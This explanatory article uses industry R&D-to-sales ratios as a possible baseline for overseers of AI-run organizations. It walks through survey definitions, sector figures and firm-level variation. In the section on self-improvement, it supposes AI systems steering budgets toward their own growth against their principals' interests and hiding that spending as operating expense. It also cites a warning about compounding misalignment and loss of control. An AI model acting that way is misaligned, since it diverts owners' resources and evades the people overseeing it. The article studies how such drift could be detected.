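# Research and development intensity across industries as a baseline for AI-run organizations

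## What is research and development intensity, and why apply it to an AI-run organization?

Research and development (R&D) intensity is an organization's R&D spending divided by its revenue over the same period, usually given as a percentage. A firm with $1 billion in sales and $100 million of R&D has an intensity of 10%, as does one with $10 million in sales and $1 million of R&D. Because the ratio adjusts for size, companies and government agencies can use it to compare one firm with another, or with the average for its industry. For an organization without revenue, such as an army or a regulator, the total budget can replace revenue in the calculation.

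The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, has co-sponsored an annual survey of business R&D since 1953. This gives firms run by people a long record, while organizations run by AI systems have hardly any. The reason for comparing the two is a fear that an AI-run organization might put more and more of its resources into making its own AI systems more capable, at the expense of its owners or the public. Anyone watching for that would need some idea of how much firms ordinarily spend on research, which depends first on how R&D intensity is calculated.

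### Choices that change the ratio

NCSES defines R&D as planned, creative work that seeks new knowledge or new uses for existing knowledge. It covers basic research with no immediate commercial use, applied research on a specific problem, and the development of new or improved products and processes. R&D spending includes researchers' salaries and overhead clearly tied to the research. It generally excludes routine product testing, quality control, market research, and management studies.

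In one year, a hypothetical instrument maker has worldwide sales of $1,000 million, including $600 million from its domestic operations. It spends $100 million of its own money on R&D, $90 million of it domestically. Customers pay it another $60 million to do research for them, all of which it does domestically, and its sales figures include those payments. It also buys $500 million of materials and $50 million of laboratory equipment, which it expects to last five years.

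| Version of the ratio | Calculation ($ million) | R&D intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Company-funded R&D, worldwide | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Company-funded and customer-funded R&D, worldwide | 160 / 1,000 | 16% |
| Company-funded R&D, domestic | 90 / 600 | 15% |
| Company-funded and customer-funded R&D, domestic | 150 / 600 | 25% |
| Company-funded R&D, worldwide, with equipment counted when bought | 140 / 1,000 | 14% |
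| Company-funded R&D, worldwide, over sales minus materials | 100 / 500 | 20% |

All of these results are correct. According to the National Science Board's *Research and Development*, a chapter with US data up to 2004, the most common version is company-funded R&D divided by net sales, which gives 10% here. The chapter also describes dividing by value added (sales minus the cost of materials), which people who study productivity often prefer because it leaves out what other industries produced.

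Company-funded R&D is R&D that a firm pays for itself, including work it contracts out. Customer-funded R&D is work the firm performs and a customer, often a government, pays for. The first reflects how much the firm values research and the second how much the customer does, so combining them can make a contractor seem to value research far more than it does. Firms do not always separate the two correctly. NCSES found that some federal contractors and contract research firms had reported little or no R&D because they had booked research for customers as a cost of sales, and its analysts asked the largest of these firms to resubmit their data.

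A firm that does its research in one country but sells in many has a higher R&D intensity in that country than worldwide. The instrument maker does 90% of its company-funded R&D at home but earns only 60% of its revenue there, so its domestic ratio is 1.5 times its worldwide ratio. The worldwide figure is the natural choice for an overseer concerned with a whole organization.

An industry's ratio depends on which firms are counted. If a second invented company has the same $1,000 million in sales but no R&D, the two together have an intensity of 5%, compared with 10% for the first company alone. The sales figures that NCSES uses come only from companies that perform or fund R&D, and since the 2018 survey it has also left out companies with less than $50,000 of R&D. The resulting average describes firms that have already decided to do research, so it would be too high a norm for an organization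 that might have no good reason to do any.

Computing equipment needs particular care. The US survey treats the purchase of a building, machine or computer for research as a capital expenditure, not an R&D expense. Only the asset's depreciation, the part of its price that the firm charges to each year of its life, counts as R&D expense. The instrument maker's $50 million of equipment therefore adds $10 million a year to its R&D for five years, and the $100 million above already includes this year's $10 million. When NCSES adjusts its domestic totals for comparison with other countries, it subtracts depreciation and adds purchases. The same adjustment would raise the instrument maker's company-funded R&D to $140 million this year and lower it to $90 million next year if it bought nothing more.

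When an organization suddenly expands its computing power by buying AI chips, US accounting usually spreads the cost over several years. A competitor that rents the same computing power would report the full cost at once. An overseer who compared only their R&D intensity could conclude that the two organizations had different purposes when they had only financed their computing power differently.

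The ratio can also change when revenue changes and R&D spending does not. If the instrument maker's sales fell to $800 million and its R&D spending stayed the same, its intensity would rise from 10% to 12.5%. Something similar happened to US companies on average in 2001, when research budgets held steady while sales declined, according to the National Science Board.

### How near AI-run organizations are

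An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or military in which AI systems make most operating and spending decisions. A company where AI agents write all the software is not AI-run if human executives still set the budget and choose the products. An AI-run organization's principals are the people it should serve and answer to, such as owners, citizens or a legislature.

An organization could be AI-run even if a human signs every decision. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that AI companies keep lists of what their AI systems may do without human review, but they warn that practice can depart from these lists and that human approval can be perfunctory. They also propose asking researchers how large a part AI played in high-stakes decisions, such as how to divide computing power between teams. The answers would be direct evidence of whether an organization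 had become AI-run.

Some of the most detailed public figures on a large organization come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 17, 2026) sets out measures of how much AI R&D the company's AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where its computing power goes. According to Soni (2026), in the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from about 1% in March. It collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and was not fully autonomous in any part that the company measured.

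The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026) explained how the 26% was estimated in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude evaluators rated it on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and humans only supervise. Claude was therefore assessing its own role, and the ratings measure who does the research, so people could still make every spending decision at a company with the same score.

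METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined Anthropic from inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. According to a summary by the organization Globaia, METR attributes the faster pace of research mainly to AI helping researchers. The AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. At the end point of this trend, an AI system would design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this recursive self-improvement and says "we are not there yet."

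Some very small businesses have handed over more of their daily operations to AI. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, uses a network of AI agents called Steve-001 to run three digital businesses that it bought. By the company's own figures, one had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to assess (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). Skyfall AI says in its press release that it runs the businesses "autonomously", but it also says that a human owner sets direction and makes business-critical decisions, which presumably include any large expense. The businesses are therefore borderline examples of AI-run organizations.

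Other entrepreneurs are building companies that use teams of AI agents instead of employees, for work from answering sales emails to monitoring finances, according to *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (International Business Times, 2026). These companies may barely appear in official statistics. The main US survey covers companies with ten or more paid employees, and a separate one covers those with one to nine, so neither would include a company with no employees. No AI-run organization large enough to compare with a drug company or a defense contractor has a published record of its spending.

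### The worry about self-improvement, and the objection to it

Self-improvement spending is the money and computing power that an AI-run organization devotes to making its own AI systems more capable. It only partly overlaps with R&D. If an AI-run drug company paid for clinical trials, they would raise its R&D intensity but wouldn't count as self-improvement spending. If it bought chips to train a better version of the system that manages it, most of the cost would not count as R&D in the first year.

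Some self-improvement costs almost nothing. Stanciuc reports that two of Skyfall's agents once got stuck passing a website update back and forth, and the system changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent now settles such disputes. An accountant probably wouldn't count this change as research. The US definition of research and development also excludes much software work, including routine debugging, adding functions to existing programs, and writing new software with known methods.

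The overlap is much greater at an AI developer, because the system the company improves is also the product it sells. Drawing the boundary still takes judgment. Anthropic put about 6% of its AI research computing power into safety work during a sample week in July 2026, and Soni notes that when work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

Chan and colleagues propose two measures for AI companies, which are the closest published measures to self-improvement spending. The first is how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, internal use of AI agents and service to customers. The second is the share of R&D spending that goes to computing. Neither is measured relative to revenue. If the instrument maker spent $70 million of its $100 million research budget on computing, the second measure would be 70%, but its R&D intensity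 would still be 10%. Chan and colleagues propose both as signs of how far AI has taken over research, and they don't suggest that a high figure means disloyalty.

That further step is an inference about drift, a lasting shift in an organization's conduct away from what its principals want. More capable AI systems help with almost any aim, so almost any organization has some reason to invest in them. But the principals want things such as medicines, profits or security, and another improvement is worth buying only if it brings more of those than the same money would bring elsewhere. In an AI-run organization, the systems that would be improved also set the budget for improving them. If a flaw in their training led them to favor their own growth, they could keep shifting the budget toward self-improvement after the principals had stopped gaining from it.

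The principals might be slow to notice misdirected research spending. The National Science Board points out that R&D does not generate revenue directly the way production does, and that a firm can trim it with little short-term effect on sales. A firm can also misdirect research money for some time before its sales suffer. Meanwhile, the AI systems would be getting harder to supervise. Chan and colleagues expect automated researchers to produce more work for people to review, some of it harder to understand, although they also expect AI to help with the reviewing. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic has warned that under full recursive self-improvement, initially rare misaligned behavior could build on itself, becoming more common and harder to explain, and that people could end up losing control. Anthropic is describing flaws that pass from one AI system to the next, and does not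 claim that a rising budget reveals them.

If an AI-run organization were putting 30% of its budget into its own improvement, a baseline would help an overseer judge whether that was a lot.

But honest firms also use research to serve their customers. According to the National Science Board, most business R&D aims at new and improved goods, services and processes, and firms try to choose the level of R&D that maximizes future profits. Self-improvement can be part of the service. Skyfall AI advertises it as a reason to trust Steve with a business, and an owner who bought the system on that promise could reasonably complain if it never improved.

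Better AI can even make a sharp rise in spending the sensible course. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (R&D computing power)^0.45.

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of research labor. With computing power unchanged, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Each additional unit of computing power also becomes worth about 46% more, because there are more good ideas to test on it. If the price of computing and the value of progress stay the same, a firm that was spending the right amount before should double its computing power, which brings progress to twice its original rate. Revenue may take longer to grow, and until it does, the firm's R&D intensity would rise even though everyone in the firm is doing what the owners want.

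Chan and colleagues give several other reasons why computing might take a larger share of research budgets, including bigger training runs, a change in the price of computing, and waste. Of these, only waste would be a fault, and a wasteful organization is not necessarily self-serving. A low ratio would not rule out self-serving behavior either, because the organization could be mislabeling spending on self-improvement as ordinary operating expense.

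## What do drug, chip, software and defense companies spend on research and development?

US companies that perform or pay for research spent 5.1% of their domestic sales on it in 2023. Chip companies spent about five times that share, drug companies more than three times, and software publishers nearly three times. The ratios below come from NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, which covers the 2023 round of its business survey. The dollar and staffing figures come from a companion table, *Worldwide, domestic, and foreign R&D paid for by the company and others*.

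| Industry (2023) | R&D intensity | R&D performed in the US ($ billion) | Share of worldwide R&D performed abroad | US R&D cost per R&D employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 25.8% | 50.1 | 29% | $444,000 |
| Research services | 21.5% | 34.2 | 28% | $257,000 |
| Pharmaceuticals and medicines | 17.8% | 126.0 | 15% | $683,000 |
| Software publishers | 14.6% | 52.0 | 21% | $349,000 |
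| Computer systems design | 11.8% | 25.4 | 18% | $238,000 |
| All companies with R&D | 5.1% | 721.8 | 17% | $339,000 |

Most of this money goes to turning knowledge into products. Development took 79% of it, applied research 15% and basic research 6%.

The ratios count all the R&D that a company performs in the United States, whoever pays for it. Companies paid for $635 billion of the $722 billion themselves, so the company-funded ratio for US business as a whole is about 4.5%, only slightly below the full ratio. The difference is much larger for research services. Companies in that industry received about $19 billion for R&D from other US companies, $4 billion from the federal government and $4 billion from foreign companies, which together covered nearly four-fifths of the research they performed. They funded the other $7 billion or so themselves, which lowers their ratio from 21.5% to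 roughly 4.5% of sales, no higher than the average for all companies.

*Useful Stats*, published by SSTI, a US nonprofit that follows regional technology policy, gives a newer total for business R&D of $765 billion in the 2024 survey, up 6.9% from 2023. That is only 6.0% more than the $722 billion NCSES first published for 2023, so the agency has presumably revised the earlier total downward. If sales had not grown in 2024, the overall ratio of R&D to sales would have risen from 5.1% to 5.4%. The ratios for individual industries could have changed more.

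Some companies also revised their reporting practices during the survey behind the 2023 figures, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Such a revision can move a company's ratio up or down even if its R&D work stays the same.

### Why a survey and a company's accounts disagree

The European Commission's annual EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard instead uses the published accounts of the 2,000 companies in the world that invest most in R&D. It covers each company's operations in all countries and leaves out research that customers pay for. An industry's ratio can therefore differ a good deal between the Scoreboard and the US survey without either being wrong.

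Geography accounts for some of the difference, especially in chips. Semiconductor and component companies in the US survey employed 113,000 R&D staff at home and 144,000 abroad. The foreign staff made up more than half of the R&D workforce but only 29% of the spending, because they cost about $145,000 each, a third of the domestic figure.

NCSES leaves each company to calculate the domestic sales used in the domestic ratio, but its guidance is to include revenue from foreign operations and subsidiaries. A company that follows this guidance divides its domestic research by sales that are partly foreign, which lowers the ratio. NCSES does not publish how much difference this makes in each industry.

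The two sources also treat outsourced research differently. If a drug company pays a contractor $40 million to run a clinical trial, the drug company's accounts, and therefore the Scoreboard, include the $40 million in its own R&D. The US survey assigns R&D to the company that performs it, so its published ratios count the trial under research services, not pharmaceuticals. This avoids counting the trial twice in the national total, but it means the survey's 17.8% for pharmaceuticals omits spending like this. The ratio in a company's own accounts is a closer measure of what it chooses to spend on research.

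The Scoreboard's averages also depend on which companies it includes. In the US survey, companies with 10 to 249 domestic employees had an R&D intensity of 11%, compared with 4.6% for those with 25,000 or more. The Scoreboard leaves out most small companies because they spend too few dollars on R&D, which tends to lower its averages. It also leaves out large companies that do little research, which tends to raise them. The net effect will vary by industry.

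A world list also consists mostly of non-American companies. *Tracking R&D Leadership* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 521 US firms, 334 Chinese firms and 505 firms from other countries that invested in R&D in advanced industries in 2024. For foreign-owned companies, the US survey covers only their American businesses.

If an AI-run organization has worldwide accounts, its overseer should therefore compare it with other companies' worldwide accounts, not with the survey's 25.8% for chips.

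### Drugs, chips and software

A drug company begins by searching for a compound that acts on a disease, then tests it in the laboratory and in animals. Trials in people usually have three phases: small trials to check safety, larger ones to find a dose and look for signs of benefit, and trials that may enroll thousands of patients to show that the drug works. The company has to make the experimental drug, pay hospitals to treat and follow the patients, and analyze the results. Most candidates fail at some stage, and the company's R&D spending includes the money spent on them.

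This helps explain why US drug companies spend $683,000 for each R&D employee, about twice the average for all industries. Salaries cannot account for most of that gap. The companies also spent $8.2 billion in 2023 on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets for research, 22% of what all US businesses spent on such assets. Only the yearly depreciation on these assets counts toward the 17.8%.

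Foreign companies, many of them parents of the US businesses, paid for about $9 billion of the industry's $126 billion. Without that money the ratio would be about 16.5%. Whether to exclude it depends on the question being asked. The survey counts the Swiss parent of an American laboratory as an outside source of funds, though it is not a customer in the ordinary sense.

Chip companies pay for two kinds of research and development: chip design and process development. Designing a chip means describing its circuits, simulating them repeatedly to find mistakes, and making test chips, which requires an expensive set of masks to print the pattern on silicon. Process development means learning to manufacture smaller or better transistors reliably, which requires a working production line of expensive machines. Intel does both. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them, and Taiwan's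 TSMC makes chips that its customers design.

When Nvidia buys chips from TSMC, part of the price pays for TSMC's process research, but Nvidia records the whole price as a cost of goods, not as R&D. The companies that build chipmaking machines also do research, but the US survey counts them under machinery. They performed $6.5 billion of R&D in the United States in 2023. So even the highest ratio in the table leaves out some of the research behind a chip. Similarly, if an AI-run organization bought its models from an outside developer, its R&D intensity would leave out the developer's research that it helped pay for.

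Software companies spend their R&D money mostly on engineers' pay. Software publishers spend $349,000 on R&D per R&D employee, close to the average for all industries, and they need no patients or production line. The category is narrower than the everyday meaning of "software company." Publishers performed $52.0 billion of the information sector's $195.4 billion of R&D. Data processing and hosting companies performed another $53.1 billion, and a group that includes web search and internet publishing performed $87.0 billion. Companies that build systems to order for clients fall under computer systems design, which is outside the information sector. An analyst who used the publishers' 14.6% as the norm for technology companies would be relying on about a quarter of the information sector's R&D.

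Equipment purchases can distort a single company's ratio but hardly affect these averages. US companies bought $38 billion of assets for domestic R&D in 2023 and included $26.6 billion of depreciation in their R&D expenses. Counting the purchases instead of the depreciation would raise the national ratio from 5.1% to about 5.2%. Information companies spent $7.8 billion on research assets, equal to 4% of their R&D. The averages offer little help in judging an organization in the middle of a large purchase of computing power for research, because its asset purchases would be much larger relative to its R&D.

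### Defense, where the customer pays for much of the research

The US survey has no defense category, and the closest is aerospace products and parts. Companies in that category performed $37.6 billion of R&D in the United States in 2023, with about $27 billion going to aircraft, engines and aircraft parts and $10.6 billion to missiles, spacecraft and related parts. These figures include civilian products such as airliners and commercial satellites.

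Some military research is counted under other industries. Makers of navigation and detection instruments, such as radar, performed $4.8 billion of R&D and are classified under electronics. Makers of tanks and other armored vehicles are listed with only $25 million. That figure is so small because NCSES assigns each company to one industry, based on the main activity of its domestic R&D. A large contractor that builds tanks and other products may well have all its research counted under another industry.

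The federal government paid for $19 billion of aerospace R&D, about half the total. In computer and electronic products, where R&D spending was far larger, it paid for less than 2%. Excluding federal money cuts aerospace's R&D intensity roughly in half, for example from 10% to 5%. Other customers probably paid for some of the research too, which would make the company-funded ratio even lower.

Under a typical development contract, the government pays a company to design a new aircraft or missile, build a few prototypes and test them extensively to prove that they work. The company does the research and books the payment as revenue. Large contractors usually spend only a few percent of sales on research they fund themselves.

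A hypothetical contractor shows how much the two versions of the ratio can differ. It has $1,000 million in sales, including $100 million that customers pay it for research, and it spends another $30 million of its own money on research. It then wins a contract worth $250 million a year to develop a missile and spends all of it on that work.

| | Before the contract | After the contract |
|---|---|---|
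| Sales ($ million) | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Company-funded R&D ($ million) | 30 | 30 |
| Customer-funded R&D ($ million) | 100 | 350 |
| Company-funded R&D intensity | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| R&D intensity including customer-funded work | 13.0% | 30.4% |

The contractor's own research budget has not changed, yet the combined ratio has more than doubled and the company-funded ratio has fallen by a fifth. If AI systems ran this company, an overseer who watched only the combined ratio might suspect that they had chosen to do much more research, when the customer had made that decision. An overseer who watched only the company-funded ratio might think they had cut research spending. The dollar amounts, split by who paid, would correct both mistakes.

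The line between company-funded and government-funded defense R&D is blurry because US procurement rules let contractors include reasonable costs of their own research in the overhead they charge to government contracts. The company decides what to study and pays first, but taxpayers may end up covering part of the bill. Company-funded defense R&D is therefore best understood as research the company chose. That choice is what matters for detecting drift, because a self-serving contractor could prefer research whose subject it controls and whose cost it can partly pass on.

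### The research share of a military budget

A military's R&D intensity is the share of its budget that goes to research and development. The US Defense Department requests money for research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) under a separate heading, which has made up roughly a sixth of the total in recent budgets.

That is close to the 17.8% for drug companies, but only by coincidence. A military spends most of its budget on pay, fuel, maintenance and weapons, so its research share rises if the government cuts troops and falls if it orders more ships. RDT&E is also broader than ordinary research. Besides laboratory science and prototypes, it pays for running test ranges and upgrading weapons already in service.

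The Pentagon's RDT&E figure, well over $100 billion a year, is hard to reconcile with what companies report. NCSES found that US businesses performed only $32 billion of R&D for the entire federal government in 2023, including civilian agencies such as NASA. Some of the difference goes to government laboratories and universities, which the business survey does not cover. Some pays for testing and upgrades that a company might not count as R&D, and some is probably research that federal contractors booked as a cost of sales.

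The two sets of figures partly overlap. A payment to develop a missile counts toward both the military's research share and the contractor's customer-funded R&D, so adding the two would count it twice.

The share of an AI-run military's budget that goes to research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) would be a poor measure of its spending on self-improvement. Most of that money would go to aircraft, missiles and other equipment that the AI systems might use but that would not make them more capable. Computing power bought for the AI could be recorded under procurement or operations instead. An overseer would have to track spending on the AI across all three categories, because it could rise sharply without changing the RDT&E share.

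## How much do the ratios vary over time and between firms in one industry?

Large US drug companies spent about 9% of their worldwide sales on research in 1980 and about 16% in 2000. The ratio rose by an average of roughly a third of a percentage point a year, so an overseer who compared each year with the last would hardly have noticed the change, but one who still used the 1980 average as a norm in 2000 would have found most of the industry suspicious. A chip company's ratio can change by more in two years than the drug companies' ratio did in those twenty, often because its sales have changed.

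### Industry averages over the decades

Most of the rise in the drug industry's ratio came in the 1980s, as clinical trials grew longer and enrolled more patients, and the ratio has risen more slowly since. The ratio in the US business survey, which is defined differently, also rose, from 16.1% in 2021 to 17.8% in 2023.

Semiconductor sales go through cycles. Customers order too many chips during a shortage, then use up their stocks and stop ordering, and a factory begun in the boom may open in the slump. In 2001 worldwide chip sales fell by about 32%. A company that had been spending 15% of its sales on research and kept its budget unchanged would have ended up spending 22%. Averages over several years remove most of this movement, and for US chip companies they have mostly been between 15% and 20% since the 1990s.

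In software, by contrast, Microsoft's ratio of research spending to revenue fell from about 16% in fiscal 2000 to about 12% in fiscal 2024, although the spending itself grew from $3.8 billion to $29.5 billion. Part of the decline may come from a change in what Microsoft sells, because renting out data centers probably needs less research per dollar of revenue than selling Windows did.

Defense research rises and falls with government policy. The closest long-running measure covers all federally funded research performed by US businesses, including work for civilian agencies such as NASA. NCSES estimates this research, in constant 2017 dollars, at $46.8 billion in 1966, $28.3 billion in 1975 and $54.1 billion in 1987. By 2002 it had fallen to $21.7 billion, 60% below the 1987 peak. The decline began before the Cold War ended, and by 1989 the total was already down 15%. Contractors' other sales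 to the Pentagon also shrank in the 1990s, so their ratio of customer-funded research to sales may have fallen by much less than 60%.

Federally funded business research then recovered to $44.7 billion in 2009, but the recovery may partly reflect a change in measurement. The total rose by about a third, from $30.8 billion in 2007 to $41.3 billion in 2008, the first year of a redesigned survey. NCSES says there is no conclusive evidence that the redesign caused breaks in its data. Still, because the jump coincided with the redesign, it is weak evidence of a surge in research.

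The federal share of US business R&D funding fell from about 11% in 2011 to about 4% in 2023, while the share that companies funded themselves rose from just over 81% to 88%, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis figures reported in EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending* (2026). If the ratio of all R&D to sales had stayed at 5% over those years, the company-funded ratio would have risen from about 4.1% to 4.4%. A long series of ratios that include all R&D can therefore understate growth in company-funded R&D.

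### Real change and measurement, 2021 to 2023

The figures below cover three consecutive rounds of the US survey, from 2021 to 2023. The 2021 figures come from NCSES's *Domestic net sales, R&D, and R&D-to-sales ratio* (2024), and the 2022 figures come from NCSES's *Domestic net sales, R&D, and R&D-to-sales ratio* (2025). For individual industries, the change in sales uses 2023 sales calculated by dividing that year's R&D by its R&D-to-sales ratio.

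| Industry | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Change in R&D, 2021–23 | Change in sales, 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 20.4% | 23.5% | 25.8% | +6% | −16% |
| Research services | 41.2% | 29.0% | 21.5% | 0% | +92% |
| Pharmaceuticals and medicines | 16.1% | 16.9% | 17.8% | +26% | +13% |
| Software publishers | 12.9% | 13.7% | 14.6% | +33% | +17% |
| Computer systems design | 10.2% | 12.1% | 11.8% | +24% | +8% |
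| All companies with R&D | 4.6% | 4.9% | 5.1% | +20% | +7% |

Research intensity rose in drugs and software because research spending grew about twice as fast as sales. The two largest changes in the table had other causes.

The ratio for research services fell by almost half between 2021 and 2023 because the industry's reported sales rose from $83 billion to about $159 billion, with a 65% jump in 2022 alone. Its research spending was about $34 billion in both 2021 and 2023, after rising to nearly $40 billion in 2022. Contract laboratories are unlikely to have almost doubled their sales in two years and ended up doing no more research. NCSES warns that more than half of the industry's R&D estimate in both 2021 and 2022 came from imputation, which fills in missing answers, and reweighting, which lets the companies that replied stand for those that did not. It also names this industry's reporting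 as a known source of error, partly because some contract research firms booked customers' research as a cost of sales.

Classification may matter even more. NCSES reviews each company's industry every year, and when it moves a company to another industry, all the company's sales move too. Suppose one company with $40 billion in sales and $3 billion of research had moved into research services after 2021. The industry's ratio would have dropped from 41% to 30% without any company changing its behavior. NCSES does not identify the companies in its survey, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened, but the fall from 41% to 21.5% more plausibly reflects a change in the data than in how research firms spend.

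Aerospace has a similar problem. Its ratio rose from 6.9% in 2021 to 9.9% in 2022 because measured R&D grew by 65%. More than half of the 2021 estimate again came from imputation and reweighting, and NCSES lists large defense contractors' reporting as another known source of error. Federally funded business research as a whole fell by about a fifth in 2021 and nearly recovered in 2022. Gaps in reporting could explain that pattern more easily than many weapons programs being canceled and then restored.

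Reporting revisions had the opposite effect in 2023, when some companies stopped counting spending that did not meet the survey's definition of R&D. NCSES says this caused a "meaningful decrease" in the 2023 total, and it will not revise its estimates for 2022 and earlier to match. If drug and software companies were among those that removed spending, their true increases were larger than the table shows.

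Even the national average rose partly because sales fell. Companies' R&D grew by 4.4% in 2023, while their domestic sales fell from $14.11 trillion to $14.02 trillion, according to NCSES's *Domestic sales for companies located in the United States* (2025).

### Intel, Nvidia and the effect of revenue

The chip industry's ratio rose from 20.4% to 25.8% mostly because sales fell. If sales had stayed at their 2021 level, the ratio would have reached only 21.6%. An industry-wide slump does not fully explain the fall in sales, because worldwide chip sales rose by about 3% in 2022 before dropping about 8% in 2023.

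Much of the decline may have come from Intel. According to its annual reports, its revenue fell from $79.0 billion in 2021 to $54.2 billion in 2023, as demand for personal computers weakened and competitors took some of its customers. Its R&D spending rose slightly, from $15.2 billion to $16.0 billion, so its R&D intensity went from 19% to 30%. The survey counts domestic sales by its own rules, so its figures do not exactly match Intel's, but Intel's $25 billion drop in revenue is large compared with the industry's measured drop of $38 billion.

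Nvidia's R&D intensity, by contrast, fell when demand for its AI chips rose sharply. The figures below are from its annual reports, for fiscal years that end in late January.

| Fiscal year ending | Revenue ($ billion) | R&D ($ billion) | R&D intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 26.9 | 5.3 | 19.6% |
| January 2023 | 27.0 | 7.3 | 27.2% |
| January 2024 | 60.9 | 8.7 | 14.2% |
| January 2025 | 130.5 | 12.9 | 9.9% |

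In the first of these intervals, Nvidia's revenue hardly changed and its research budget grew by 39%, so the ratio rose for the reason an overseer would expect. Over the next two years, the budget grew by another 76% to a record high, but the ratio fell by almost two-thirds because revenue rose to nearly five times its earlier level.

An AI-run organization in Nvidia's position could increase its self-improvement spending by three-quarters and still see its R&D intensity fall to a level modest for a chip company, because its revenue grew faster. An organization in Intel's position could reach an R&D intensity of 30% by roughly maintaining its existing research while its revenue fell. An overseer would need to see R&D spending and revenue separately to tell these cases apart.

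### Differences between firms in one industry

AstraZeneca spent about 16% of its sales on research between 2000 and 2015, and Bayer about 8%, though both count as drug companies (Coad, 2017, *Persistent heterogeneity of R&D intensities within sectors*). The two firms are not fully comparable, because Bayer also sold pesticides and plastics in those years, which need less research than drugs. Part of the spread in ratios within an industry comes from grouping firms with different businesses under one label.

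Studying the separate businesses inside each company can reduce that problem. In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, collected accounts from large manufacturers for each line of business. Cohen, Levin and Mowery (1987), in *Firm Size and R&D Intensity*, used these accounts to study 2,494 business units belonging to 345 firms in 244 industries. They divided each unit's company-funded R&D in 1975–77 by its sales. Among units that did research, differences between industry averages accounted for nearly half of the variation in this ratio.

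The size of the unit and of its parent company together accounted for less than 1% of the variation in R&D intensity. Large firms at first seemed slightly more research-intensive, but most of this effect disappeared when Cohen and colleagues removed seven unusual units out of about 1,800, and the rest disappeared when they also controlled for industry. Two of the seven sold military products. Cohen and colleagues suggest that these units' company-funded R&D may have included research that the Pentagon reimbursed through overhead, or research meant to win government contracts.

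That still leaves more than half of the variation within industries. Scott (1984), in *Firm versus Industry Variability in R&D Intensity*, asked whether differences between parent companies explain some of it, using data from the same program on 3,550 lines of business owned by 474 companies in 1975. If one company's units all tend to spend more on R&D than their industry averages, the likely cause is a policy or ability they share.

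Company and industry together explained 49% of the variation in Scott's data. About a third of that clearly came from the company and a third from the industry. The remaining third could have come from either, because research-intensive companies tend to own units in research-intensive industries. When Scott examined 20 broad industries one at a time, company effects were statistically significant in nine, compared with about one expected by chance.

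His 49% is somewhat too high because the calculation gives every company and every industry its own average. With more than 700 averages, it would explain about a fifth of the variation even in pure noise. A standard correction reduces the 49% to about 36%. The same effect inflates Cohen and colleagues' figure, but by less, since they fitted far fewer averages.

Coad's evidence is newer and covers whole companies around the world. He used the European Commission's Scoreboard for 2000–2015, with about 43,800 yearly observations of 4,627 firms. Industry, divided into 119 categories, explained 32% of the variation in R&D intensity, and country explained 9%. A company's sales alone explained 27%, but Coad attributes some of that to how the Scoreboard selects companies, since a small company is included only if its ratio is high.

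In all three studies, industry explains at most half of the variation. Most drug companies have ratios that differ from the drug industry's average, so an AI-run drug company whose ratio also differs would not be unusual.

### How far above the median is unusual?

The spread is also lopsided because the ratio cannot fall below zero, while a young biotechnology firm can spend several times its sales on research. *The Anatomy of Industry R&D Intensity Distributions* (Cohen and Klepper, 1992) found that the distributions within US manufacturing industries share certain regular features. The paper reproduces these features with a simple model in which chance determines a hidden trait that affects how much research a firm does, and the firm's size affects how much the research earns.

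Lee (2002), in *Industry R&D intensity distributions*, followed up earlier work with data on seven industries in six countries and found that firms' ratios follow a lognormal distribution, so the logarithms of the ratios form a bell curve. In such a distribution, as many firms have ratios above twice the median as below half of it. Lee attributes this shape to differences in firms' research productivity, which he finds is also lognormally distributed.

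With a lognormal distribution, an overseer needs only two numbers to work out how unusual a ratio is: the median and σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. Published studies rarely give σ for a single industry, but Coad's data allow a rough estimate. In a lognormal distribution,

mean / median = exp(σ² / 2).

The ratios in Coad's sample have a mean of 8.9% and a median of 4.2%, which gives a σ of about 1.23 if they are lognormally distributed. Using the standard deviation of 12.9% instead of the median gives about 1.06. The two estimates differ because the ratios are not exactly lognormal. This is partly because Coad left out firms whose research spending exceeded their sales.

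Both estimates are too high for a single industry because they include differences between industries, such as drugs and steel. If industry accounts for 32% of the variation in the logarithms of the ratios, as it does for the ratios themselves, multiplying each estimate by √0.68 removes those differences and leaves a σ of roughly 0.9 to 1.0. The table applies these values, and a more cautious 0.8, to an invented industry with a median of 15%.

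| σ | Firms above 30% (twice the median) | Ratio that 5% of firms exceed | Simple average of firms' ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% | 56% | 20.7% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 66% | 22.5% |
| 1.0 | 24% | 78% | 24.7% |

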